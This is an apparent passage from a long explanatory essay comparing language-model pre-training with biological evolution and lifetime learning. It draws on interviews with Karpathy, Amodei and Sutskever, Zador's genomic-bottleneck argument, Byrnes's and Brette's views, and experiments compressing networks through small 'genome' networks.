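Karpathy's example was a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. Pre-training gives a model a similar head start. By imitating documents from the internet, the model acquires enough knowledge and intelligence for reinforcement learning to work. Karpathy therefore called pre-training "crappy evolution" and described it as "the practically possible version with our technology".

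He had serious reservations about taking inspiration from brains. Animals came from a very different optimisation process, he said, and "we're not actually running that process". Engineers train models to imitate people, and he thinks the result is a different kind of intelligence, more like a ghost than an animal.

Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through about three gigabytes of DNA. He argued that a model's weights are already a brain, whereas an animal's brain has to grow. Evolution therefore seemed to him closer to finding an algorithm for learning during life, while pre-training supplies knowledge. Karpathy agreed that there was "some miraculous compression going on" and that the genome must encode learning algorithms. But he replied that pre-training both fills the model with knowledge and produces the internal circuits that make in-context learning possible. He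 suspected that the knowledge was holding models back, and he wanted to find ways to remove much of it and keep what he called the "cognitive core".

This reply supports the evolution view, but only for half of what pre-training does. Elsewhere in the interview, Karpathy compared the knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the model's current input to working memory. These analogies compare the model to a person learning within a single lifetime. He seems to use whichever analogy fits the point he is making, which is reasonable for an engineer but makes his analogies weak evidence for either view.

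### The objections and the retraction

Patel's point about growth also applies to the table in the LessWrong post, because gradient descent changes weights directly, whereas a mutation affects behaviour only through development. The post's author recognised part of the problem, noting that network architectures are much simpler than the mechanisms that decode DNA. One commenter preferred a comparison close to Byrnes's table, which matched DNA with training code, development with the training loop, and evolution with both automated design searches and "grad student descent", a joking name for researchers' trial and error.

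Development also affects what a small change can do. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the example of fruit flies that grow an extra eye when a regulatory gene is active in the wrong place, because that one change sets off the whole process of building an eye. They argue that ordinary networks have no comparable switches for turning whole learned components on and off. They think machine learning resembles evolution as described by an older theory, which covered gradual change in populations but left out how organisms develop.

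In the longest critical comment on the post, the commenter objected that comparing the weights to DNA and a conversation to a lifetime reverses the proportions. A person has trillions of synapses but only billions of DNA base pairs, so the commenter estimated that people learn something like 99.9% of what they know, measured by synapse strengths, during their own lives. In a language model, the weights hold far more information than the current input. The commenter thought the weights and context were more like all of a person's synapses and their short-term memory.

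The author made three replies:

- The table was about roles. Engineers had borrowed ideas for the training loop from brains, so it might well work more like a brain than like evolution. It could still have evolution's role, which is to produce the thing that then acts and learns.
- If context is short-term memory, something should turn it into long-term memory, and the author asked whether models have any such mechanism.
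- A small genome might specify a great deal. A short program in a high-level language can become very long when a compiler translates it for a machine, and synapses have to manipulate information as well as store it. The author guessed that ten megabytes of condensed Python would be more than enough to automate a human, if anyone knew what to write.

The third reply is a fair reason not to treat the number of synapses as a measure of knowledge. But it doesn't show that the genome contains what an adult knows, and the genome certainly doesn't contain facts about Lincoln.

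The author was eventually persuaded on most points, added a note saying they no longer endorsed most of the post, and listed its mistakes at the end. They called the belief that people need much more data from evolution than their surroundings can provide "a cached thought", which still felt true but lacked compelling support. The post had also treated the language a child hears as all the relevant evidence, although children also see, touch and do things that help them work out what words mean. The author called this "a very good objection to everything else I wrote". They also noted that people have several kinds of memory and pick up new ways of learning as they go, some of which may have no analogue in machine learning.

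The author had also become less confident that in-context learning, ordinary training and meta-learning are deeply distinct. *Nested Learning* (2025) takes a similar idea much further and describes pre-training as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. On that account, pre-training and in-context learning seem separate because nothing transfers what a model works out in context to its slower-changing weights. Whether training is more like evolution or learning within a lifetime would then depend partly on where one divides a range of learning speeds. In today's models, however, the division still has large effects, because what a model learns in context disappears when the conversation ends.

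### What a successor inherits

Pope argues against the evolution analogy on the grounds that engineers can pass on a model's weights, whereas no animal inherits its parents' learned synapses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard pipeline for training a language model as an elaborate form of transfer learning, in which each phase begins with weights from an earlier one. A company can also continue pre-training an existing model on newer text, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes as a way of renewing the model's knowledge. If weights are DNA, then this DNA records what the parent learned. Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life.

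Fernando and colleagues compared the two kinds of inheritance using a simulated cheetah. In one task, it had to run at a target speed that rose slightly from one 30-second episode to the next. Networks that kept their learned weights and passed them on did better than networks that returned to their inherited weights before each episode, because the speed learned in one episode was a good starting point for the next. In another task, the cheetah had to run forwards in one episode and backwards in the next. The networks that kept their learned weights got stuck running backwards, while those that returned to their inherited weights evolved to learn either direction quickly. This second result comes from only two evolutionary runs of each kind.

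Keeping what a parent learned therefore saves work when the next task is similar, but removes some of the pressure to become a fast learner. In the sine-wave experiments, that pressure came from resetting the weights to their starting values before every task. Pre-training resets a model's activations but never its weights. This may partly explain why language models can pick up a new word from a few sentences in their input but are hard to teach through a few small changes to their weights.

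## The views that training falls in between, or matches neither

Pre-training starts from random weights and produces a model with both general abilities, which animals largely inherit, and knowledge of particular facts, which people have to learn during their lives. This is the main reason for thinking that training does part of what evolution does and part of what learning within a lifetime does. Others consider the same biology and doubt that training corresponds to either.

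### "Supervised evolution"

Zador argued for the intermediate view in 2019, when the most successful networks used supervised learning. In supervised learning, the training data come with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "giraffe". One network that answered questions about pictures had learned from more than ten million examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need about four months to collect that many answers. Most of what a child sees is never labeled by anyone.

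Some researchers concluded that children must have a much better learning algorithm, one that needs no labels. Zador thought this could be only part of the answer, because many animals have almost no time to learn anything. A spider can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When a mother of one species fosters pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her.

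According to Zador, evolution extracts regularities from the world much as learning does, but over a far longer time. He compares it to reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. A network that starts with random weights has not evolved, so its training has to supply what evolution and learning together supply in an animal. He therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" a name as "supervised learning".

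He meant "inaccurate" seriously, because evolution, unlike learning or gradient descent, can change connections only by way of the genome.

Zador also explains why the balance between evolution and learning varies. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally skilled, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive to breed and its generations are shorter. The second can prevail only if learning eventually makes it more skilled than the first, which is likely when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows locally.

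Animals therefore fall at different points between pure instinct and pure learning, and the same animal can fall at different points for different skills. Pre-training has to teach a model the equivalents of both the tendency and the location, and it stores them in the same weights with nothing to mark which is which. This is partly why it is hard to keep a "cognitive core" and discard the knowledge, as Karpathy hopes to do.

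### Amodei's scale

In February 2026 Dario Amodei set out a more detailed version in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He began with a puzzle. Models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters, yet once trained they adapt well to whatever is in their input. His tentative explanation was that a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a model starts from random weights and has to make up the difference. He arranged the human processes from slowest to fastest and placed the model's between them:

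| Human process | Language model process |
|---|---|
| Evolution | |
| | Pre-training and reinforcement learning |
| Long-term learning | |
| | In-context learning |
| Short-term learning | |
| Immediate reaction | |

Reinforcement learning here means the stage after pre-training, when the model practises on tasks such as mathematics problems. Amodei thought it a "red herring" to treat this stage as different from pre-training in this comparison. He didn't say what corresponds to immediate reaction, though the obvious candidate is the calculation that produces a single token.

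The scale makes a model's need for so much text less puzzling. The model doesn't necessarily learn badly if some of that text supplies what a child inherits. On this scale, in-context learning can also be more than holding information briefly. Amodei pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words, and that a programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term".

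It is less clear what the scale measures. If it measures time, a training run takes weeks or months, which is much shorter than a childhood. If it measures the amount of language, a model trained on trillions of tokens falls beyond the evolutionary end, because that is more than Grimmer's estimate for 100,000 years of human ancestors. Gradient descent changes connections directly, as an animal's learning does, but a successor model can inherit the results, as offspring inherit genes. Pre-training is intermediate only if one averages these answers. Averaging can mislead, because it suggests that pre-training has a moderate amount of each property when it has some fully and lacks others.

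Patel objected that if pre-training resembles evolution, its inefficiency is excusable, but it should produce a system that learns quickly from its context. He asked why, in that case, companies were building so many reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings for particular skills such as using Slack. A new employee can learn Slack without a training programme for it. He had earlier raised a similar objection on behalf of Sutton, who doubts that a system with the core of human learning would need separate environments for Excel, PowerPoint and web browsers.

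Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic, which aims to get models to generalise, not to teach them every possible skill. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow collection of literary text, and this did not make the model much better at predicting other kinds of writing. It trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and that model began to generalise. Amodei remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices. The model had never seen that exact list, but it continued the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. He expected reinforcement learning to begin to generalise in the same way as training expanded from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

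This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a testable forecast. If broad training produces a general ability, a model that has practised with fifty office programs should learn the next one from its manual. If companies have to keep building a new environment for each program, reinforcement learning corresponds to what a person does in the first weeks of a job, and it belongs further down the scale. Patel's own experience made him doubtful. He still hired people to choose clips from transcripts, because a model did the job fairly well but he had no way to help it improve over several months. When Amodei said that coding agents manage without such learning, Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually good external memory, which few other jobs have.

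Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had raised a different difficulty with Patel in November 2025. He accepted that evolution may explain why people learn so quickly in vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever believed he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But mathematics and programming didn't exist for most of our ancestors' history. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he reasoned, they may simply have "better machine learning, period".

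If Sutskever is right, a model's lack of evolutionary ancestry explains only some of its need for data. But a recent skill can depend on older abilities. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) cites evidence from developmental psychology that people have built-in biases about number, space and agency. Any of these could help someone learn mathematics. Sutskever's argument is therefore stronger for programming than for arithmetic, and it doesn't rule out an inherited advantage in either.

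### Brette's objections

The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), rejects a comparison that many of these discussions take for granted, between a brain and something that can be programmed. A programmable system, in his sense, has parts that someone can set however they like in order to reach a goal. People sometimes say that evolution programmed the brain by setting its synaptic weights. Brette makes two objections:

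- Evolution doesn't set synaptic weights, because the genome doesn't encode them. He thinks it contains no map of the brain at all, even at the level of whole areas. It specifies proteins and constrains how an embryo develops.
- Programming means writing instructions to achieve a goal, and evolution has no goal. It selects among random changes, most of them unspecific. A mutation might lead to a bigger brain or different folds, but it doesn't add a connection between two chosen neurons.

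He also denies that a brain programs itself through synaptic plasticity, since synapses change according to particular biological processes, and a cat, for example, can't rewire itself to play chess.

These objections count strongly against matching DNA with a model's weights, because gradient descent calculates a separate change for every weight and mutation doesn't. They count less strongly against the idea that training and evolution have similar roles, because training isn't programming in Brette's sense either. Engineers choose the objective, but a fixed rule determines the changes, and nobody decides what any weight should be.

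The practical difference between Brette's denial of a map and Byrnes's claim that the genome specifies large-scale wiring may be small, though the two seem to conflict. The fostered deer mice show that inherited differences can reliably produce differences in complicated behaviour. A genome could do this by constraining development in the same way each time, without containing a description of a burrow or of the circuit for digging one.

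*A framework for parsing heritable information* (2019) adds that an animal inherits more than its genome. A fertilised egg also contains an arrangement of molecules that can read and copy DNA, and this arrangement recurs in each generation. The instructions for making an organism are therefore partly in the DNA sequence and partly in the cell. Training code similarly needs a compiler and suitable chips to run, so the cell's role in inheritance complicates the genome's place in every proposed table without favouring any of them.

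In his summary of his book *The brain, in theory*, Brette proposes treating the brain as a "self-organized, developing community of living entities". Because the brain is alive, its cells keep using their genes after it has grown.

### Genes at work in memory

A brief experience can strengthen a synapse for minutes or hours by modifying existing proteins. For the change to last for days, the neuron usually has to make new proteins. Signals from active synapses reach the neuron's nucleus and switch on certain genes. Some of the proteins made from these genes help strengthen or enlarge the synapses that were active.

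Since the 1960s, experimenters have tested this by giving animals drugs that stop cells from making proteins. Animals given such a drug around the time of training often remember what they learned when tested soon afterwards, but not the next day. The drugs have other effects on neurons, so these experiments are not conclusive by themselves. Experiments that interfere with particular genes in sea slugs, fruit flies and mice support the same conclusion.

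A lasting memory therefore involves all three levels. Activity affects which genes a neuron uses to make proteins, and those proteins alter synapses, so the genome continues to play a role after learning begins. The levels are still distinguishable, because the DNA sequence stays the same while the cell's use of it changes.

This fits Byrnes's table, in which the genome corresponds to training code, better than it fits comparisons of the genome to weights. Training code also runs at every step of learning, since it calculates how the weights should change. A model reads its weights each time it produces a token, but reading them stores nothing permanently. Even Byrnes's version has a limit, because a company can delete the training code and go on using the model, whereas an animal needs its genes for as long as it lives.

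Brains also have no separate phases for training and use. Brette distinguishes variables, which change while a system runs, from parameters, which stay fixed unless someone alters them. In the McCulloch and Pitts model, the activity of the neurons is a variable and the connection weights are parameters. Brette argues that the modeller introduced this division and that it doesn't exist in the brain, where synaptic weights are variables too. The division does exist in a language model, but only because engineers stop training it, and methods that update weights during use would make the division less clear.

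Sleep is perhaps the closest thing an animal has to a separate training phase. But in Gaskell's account the hippocampus has already recorded new words during the day, so the waking brain is learning too. Learning can also be hard to tell from growth. Karpathy told Patel that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing.

Amodei's scale leaves out how one kind of learning affects another. In a person, short-term learning can become long-term learning through consolidation, and both depend on genes that evolution shaped. In a language model, what it learns in context doesn't automatically change its weights. Two systems could be close together on the scale and still differ in whether today's experience affects what they can do next month.

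### Comparing what learning does, without comparing how

One reply to the sceptics is that an analogy can hold for the general structure of learning without holding for its biology. Rothschild grants that AI systems use far more data than people, fail in ways people don't, and learn by algorithms that have no known biological implementation. He proposes comparing them by the problems they solve and the general form of their learning, which corresponds to Marr's computational level. He asks what we would learn about people if AI systems turned out to be good models of human learning, and leaves psychology and neuroscience to find out whether they are.

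The common form he identifies is gradual error correction. A system makes a guess, compares it with a target, and changes slightly to reduce the difference. The target needn't come from a human teacher. In a language model, it is the next token of the text. Many image generators learn from pictures with added random noise, and the target is the noise. A chess program can learn to estimate how promising a position is by using its own estimates from later in the game as targets for its earlier estimates.

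Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled examples, but he thinks brains may construct targets from experience. What happens next can correct an earlier prediction. There is also evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, which closely parallels the method in the chess example.

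His clearest historical example is a 1972 model of animal conditioning by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. In simplified form, it is:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

Here *V*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly cue *i*, such as a tone, predicts food. The sum covers all the cues present, *λ* is the amount of food that arrives, and *α* sets the speed of learning. Rescorla pointed out that this equation is virtually identical to a standard error-correction rule for artificial networks.

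The model predicts that a rat can come to expect less food from a tone even though the tone has never failed to bring food. Suppose the rat has learned, in separate sessions, that a tone means one pellet and that a light means one pellet, so each cue has a value of 1. The experimenter then presents both together, still with one pellet. The rat expects two, so the error is −1, and if *α* is 0.2, each cue's value falls to 0.8. With enough repetition, each would settle at 0.5. Experimenters have observed this kind of decline in rats. We can derive the prediction without knowing how a synapse works, so we can learn something new about animals from an analogy at this level.

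Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning, and Grimmer derives an equation for selection that resembles gradient descent. But a description loose enough to cover both evolution and learning within a lifetime can't show which of them pre-training is more like. Rothschild similarly warns that one can present almost any learning problem as supervised learning. That description is informative only when the targets are good enough for a real system to learn from.

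The rule also leaves out much of what determines how a learner will behave. It includes a learning speed but doesn't set the value, so it gives no estimate of how much data a child or a model needs. Whether learning a new word damages knowledge of old ones depends on facts about mechanism, namely how much the words' connections overlap and how quickly those connections change.

How a learner generalises depends heavily on structure that the learning rule doesn't supply. Rothschild's example is the convolutional network, which is far easier to train for vision because its design forces it to process every small area of an image in the same way. He accepts that brains may have many built-in biases too, and mentions a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that evolution has specialised people's perception, attention, motivation and movement more than their central learning mechanisms. Their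 proposal resembles Byrnes's division between innate steering and general learning, but the success of one learning rule in AI doesn't establish it.

Rothschild also distinguishes slow training from the fast processing that follows it. Gradual error correction can produce a model that reasons step by step, but that reasoning needn't itself work by gradual error correction. If a user corrects a model's mistake today, we can't tell from the form of its training whether it will make the same mistake tomorrow. That depends on whether the correction is stored where the model can use it again.

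## How much of the brain the genome specifies

Byrnes's table pairs the genome with training code, and the LessWrong table pairs it with a model's trained weights. If the genome is like training code, it should hold much less information than the connections in an adult brain, but if it is like trained weights, it should hold much more than the animal goes on to learn.

### Counting the bits

DNA is a string of four kinds of base, so each base can carry two bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. The human genome has about 3 billion bases and can therefore hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes is what the same sequence takes up as a text file, with a whole byte for each letter.)

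Zador compares this with the space needed to list every connection in a human brain. Suppose we number the neurons and write down, for each synapse, the number of the neuron it leads to. With 10¹¹ neurons, each number takes about 37 bits, because log₂ 10¹¹ is roughly 37. Zador assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ in all, so the list is longer than the genome by a factor of

$$\frac{10^{14}\times 37}{3\times 10^{9}\times 2}\approx 600{,}000$$

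Zador rounds this to six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, makes a similar estimate for the cortex alone and gets five to six orders. The list leaves out the strength of each synapse, but Zador thinks that would add only a few bits per synapse, since synapses are too noisy for their strengths to need much precision.

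The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch between the information a genome can hold and the larger amount needed to specify every connection in a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has no such bottleneck. A table with one bit for every possible pair of its 302 neurons would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, which is consistent with the genome specifying it. A human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but a human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons.

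Genomes don't have to be as small as ours. The marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger, which leads Zador to suspect that a small genome is an advantage because it favours general wiring rules over detailed ones. Even a genome as large as the lungfish's would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections of a human brain.

### What the calculation leaves open

The calculation rules out a genome that lists the brain's connections one by one. But a short rule may be enough to specify a circuit whose connections would take many bits to list, so the calculation doesn't show that experience supplies the other 99.9998% of the information. In Zador's example, each neuron in a grid connects to its four nearest neighbours. With 10¹¹ neurons, a list of the connections would be about 2,500 times too long for the human genome, yet one short rule produces all of them.

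Synapse counts therefore indicate how much a brain could store, which may be far more than it does store. The LessWrong commenter's figure of 99.9% was an estimate of capacity.

Some wiring may also be random. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes discusses the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which make up more than half the neurons in an adult brain. They are thought to mix incoming signals in a great many combinations, some of them useful to the cells that receive them. Byrnes suspects that each granule cell connects to nearby inputs at random. He isn't sure about vertebrates, but genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of cells that seem to do the same job as granule cells. Listing such connections would take an enormous number of bits, although none of that information would come from the genome or experience.

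A short rule can also specify a goal and leave the rest to learning. Another of Zador's examples is "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game. Following this instruction produces a large and intricate network, but almost all the detail comes from the search. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born knowing what a good song sounds like but not how to sing one. With enough trial and error, every bird of the species would arrive at the same kind of song. We would rightly call the song innate even though each bird had to learn the movements, so an inherited behaviour needn't have its own wiring at birth.

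### What animals can do without being taught

Zador's cases of innate behaviour differ in how much they show about the genome. The fostered deer mice show that genes can account for the difference between two complicated burrow designs, but not how much of the digging circuit is present before a mouse first digs. The place cells of rat pups show only that the brain is ready to make a map. The defensive reaction of mice to a looming shape is more specific, because it links a particular sight to a particular response.

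Face recognition, like place cells, seems to combine inherited and learned parts. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces on first sight, but they have to learn to recognise individuals. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but experiments on newborns are easy to misread. Byrnes gives the example of babies who appear to copy an adult sticking out their tongue. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this is imitation, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

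Some innate circuits may need very little information. The brainstem's superior colliculus contains maps for vision, hearing and eye movements. When an animal wears prism glasses that shift its view, the colliculus can bring the maps back into line. Byrnes guesses that this might take as few as eight adjustable numbers. Mice also have a circuit that makes them more aggressive the more fights they have won, which could work with a single adjustable number. A 750-megabyte genome could specify many circuits like these, even though it also specifies the rest of the body.

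Byrnes criticises Zador for discussing innateness in the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ greatly. If the brainstem produces the innate behaviour, the cortex could still learn from scratch. But *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments on ferrets in which cells of the visual system came to respond to edges at particular angles before the animals opened their eyes. This happened even when the experimenters silenced the spontaneous activity that might have trained the cells. The result is evidence that development can build more than large-scale wiring, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's hypothesis. That hypothesis is about whether the cortex's output is useful to the animal, and cells tuned to edges may be useless until other cells have learned to interpret them.

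### Building a network from a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability a small description can give an artificial network before it learns anything. A small network, the g-network, represented the genome and generated the weights of a large one, the p-network, which performed the task. The "p" stands for "phenotype", an organism's actual traits.

In the simplest version, each neuron in the p-network had a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the marker molecules that help real neurons find their partners. The g-network took the labels of two neurons as input and gave the strength of the connection between them as output. Running it on every relevant pair produced the p-network. The aim was to find a genome *G* that minimises

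$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

where *E*₀(*G*) is the p-network's error as first built, before any training, *H*(*G*) is the complexity of the genome, and *γ* sets how heavily complexity counts. In practice, the researchers chose a size for the g-network and then made the error as small as they could.

They started with random weights in the p-network and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could, built a new p-network from its output, and trained that briefly too. For the digit task, they repeated this cycle 500 times. Anything the small g-network couldn't reproduce was lost in each cycle, so the p-network gradually settled on weights that were effective and easy to describe.

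| Task | Weights and other parameters in the p-network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits (MNIST)** | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| **Handwritten digits (MNIST)** | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| **Photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10)** | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A p-network with random weights gets about 10% on either task. Shuffling the weights that a g-network had produced for the digit task reduced accuracy to that level, so the pattern of connections mattered, not just the range of values. On two video games, p-networks initially performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. In one game, this held up to about 3,500-fold compression.

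Ordinary networks have many more weights than they need, which partly explains these figures. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. That is only a tenfold saving, though, and the g-networks usually saved much more.

The researchers also expected the bottleneck to keep general features and discard details, so that a genome evolved for one task would help with another. In their first test, however, a p-network that started with the digit genome learned to classify pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST collection slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. It seemed to have to unlearn the digits first.

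The results were more encouraging on harder images. A network built from the CIFAR-10 genome and then trained to read house numbers in street photographs learned as fast as one that had inherited all the trained CIFAR-10 weights directly, although the genome held 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer was inherited, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data with the compressed version, compared with 4.8 with direct copying. Networks that inherited only the last two layers learned more slowly than those with a random start. The early layers apparently contained features useful for many kinds of image, while the last layers had specialised in airplanes, cats and the other CIFAR-10 categories.

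The bottleneck also affected how the network solved the task. A simulated cheetah trained directly to run often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back. With a genome that compressed its network 4.9-fold, it ran normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, this cheetah did badly at first but adapted faster than one that had inherited uncompressed weights, which had to unlearn its odd way of moving.

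In all these experiments, gradient descent trained both the p-network and the g-network. The genome also learned directly from weights that the p-network had learned through experience. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian step biologically unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect is still similar to Darwinian evolution. Their results show that small descriptions of capable networks exist, but not that mutation and selection could find them.

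None of the networks came close to 600,000-fold compression either. Larger networks may compress more, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, so the smallest possible g-network hardly grows. This does not establish that such a small genome could still describe a useful brain.

### Wiring rules based on genes

Barabási and colleagues used a model that is closer to biology. In it, two neurons connect according to which genes they express, meaning which genes they use to make proteins:

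$$W_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} X_{ia}\,O_{ab}\,X_{jb}$$

Here *X*<sub>ia</sub> is how strongly neuron *i* expresses gene *a*, and *O*<sub>ab</sub> is how much the products of genes *a* and *b* affect the connection. If one neuron expresses gene *a* at level 1, the other expresses gene *b* at level 0.5, and *O*<sub>ab</sub> is 0.8, this pair of genes adds 0.4 to the weight. At each step of training, the researchers built the network from these rules, measured its error, used backpropagation to adjust the rules, and threw the weights away. This method avoids the Lamarckian step but still relies on gradients.

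To match a simple digit classifier with 7,840 weights, the basic model needed 90% as many numbers. It did much better once gene expression depended on a neuron's position, with each gene most active at one spot on a grid and less active farther away. A larger network of this kind classified over 80% of digits correctly at about 4,000-fold compression. However, an encoding that used random numbers and no biology did about as well on the larger network, so the result may be due more to how easy the digits are than to any special power of genes.

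Barabási and colleagues also tested how well a network could be prepared to learn. The network saw one example each of five unfamiliar written characters, took two learning steps, and then had to classify new examples. They used the MAML method to adjust the wiring rules to improve performance after those steps. With tenfold compression, the network reached 90.5% accuracy, slightly better than the 89.5% of a network with no bottleneck, and with 1,000-fold compression it still reached 83.2%. Shuvaev and colleagues, by contrast, had found on CIFAR-10 that compressed networks started with higher accuracy but learned no faster. The results may differ because Shuvaev and colleagues had optimised their genomes for performance before any learning. A small genome can apparently provide either good initial performance or an ability to learn quickly, depending on which it is selected for.

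*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applied the idea to tasks that require memory. In one task, the network read a string of ones and zeros and had to report whether the sum of the last *n* digits was odd or even. The researchers trained a small module of neurons for *n* = 2, then added a copy of it each time they made the task harder. The connections inside the copies stayed fixed, as in a "reservoir", a type of network in which training adjusts only the output connections. The connections between one copy and the next had to differ, and the researchers compared training them directly with having a small g-network generate them.

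With 80 neurons in each module, direct training adds 6,400 weights for every new copy, while the g-network stays almost the same size however many copies there are. This illustrates how a short rule can build a large circuit by repetition. Both methods solved equally hard versions of the task. In the smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random changes better. They were much more alike from one copy to the next, with an average correlation of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for connections trained directly. However, some g-networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values. Backpropagation again trained both levels, so the study doesn't show what evolution could find either.

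### The genome as a generative model

If a genome isn't a list of connections, it could instead be a generative model, something that can produce new examples of a type, as Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose in *The Genomic Code*. They reject the common comparison with a blueprint because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, while DNA doesn't map onto the body in this way. They think "program" wrongly suggests explicit instructions that run in order. They consider "recipe" better, since physics and chemistry produce much of the result in both baking and embryonic development, but too vague to express mathematically.

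Their comparison is with a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network. Suppose engineers train one on pictures of horses. Its first half, the encoder, reduces each picture to a small set of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, learns to rebuild the picture from them. The numbers are too few to record every pixel, so they come to represent what horses have in common. The encoder gives a range for each number instead of an exact value, and the decoder can use numbers sampled from these ranges to draw new horses that vary in their details.

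In Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the compressed description, and development is the decoder. DNA directly encodes how strongly various molecules stick to one another. Those affinities influence which genes each cell uses, and the cells then divide, move and connect to form a body. Most traits therefore depend on many genes, and most genes affect many traits. Breeders can still change one trait without changing the averages of the others, because different combinations of genes can have independent effects. Similarly, some image generators let a user change a face's age without changing its expression.

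The comparison is least convincing for the encoder. An autoencoder's encoder computes a compressed form of a picture, but no process computes DNA from an animal. Selection only makes some existing variants more common. Mitchell and Cheney stress how indirect this is, and they leave open how evolution solves credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a system contributed to a success. The decoders also differ. An autoencoder's decoder is complete before it produces any pictures, but an embryo builds its own as it grows, because the proteins made in one cell determine which genes that cell's descendants can use.

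The LessWrong table, which matches DNA to weights, could be right in a limited sense if the genome is, as Mitchell and Cheney describe it, a network of genes whose weights evolution has set. But such a network generates a body and brain, as a g-network generates a p-network, while a language model's weights generate its behaviour directly.

### Comparing sizes across the levels

To compare the size ratios, we can use a hypothetical language model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total. Suppose its training code takes up one megabyte and someone gives it a million tokens of text. If its vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, identifying each one takes 17 bits, so the text takes up roughly two megabytes.

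As a model processes text, it saves intermediate results for each token in a cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. If the model has 32 layers and saves 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, the cache for a million tokens takes up 131 gigabytes.

| From | To | Change in size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, 0.75 GB | List of synapses, about 460,000 GB | About 600,000 times larger |
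| Training code, 0.001 GB | Weights, 16 GB | 16,000 times larger |
| Weights, 16 GB | Text in context, about 0.002 GB | About 7,500 times smaller |
| Weights, 16 GB | Cache for that text, 131 GB | About 8 times larger |

The cache is larger than the weights, but it adds no information to the text, because it can be recomputed from the text and the weights. The grid of neurons is likewise far larger than the rule that produces it. The two megabytes of text are therefore the better measure of how much information the model has received in context, though this is an upper limit, because a token the model could have predicted adds little information.

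These ratios support Byrnes's pairing of the genome with training code. In both cases, a small specification leads to a much larger store of connections, and experience or training data supplies much of the difference. Even if the training code were 100 times as long, the weights would still be 160 times larger than the code.

These figures also support the commenter's objection that the LessWrong pairing reverses the proportions. If a genome were to lifetime learning as our model's weights are to its context, a person would learn about 100 kilobytes in a lifetime, or about 47,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. People clearly learn much more than that. They may still learn far less than 460,000 gigabytes, because that figure is the size of a list of connections. To fill as much space as the genome takes up, a person would have to retain about six bits per second for 16 waking hours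 a day over 50 years. The case against the pairing is therefore strong, but weaker than synapse counts suggest.

The intermediate view is harder to judge by size. Even if pre-training had to supply all the information in the human genome, that information would fill less than 5% of our model's weights. But information that takes little space to store can take a lot of data to learn, so this figure doesn't tell us how much of the training text goes toward learning what evolution provides to humans.

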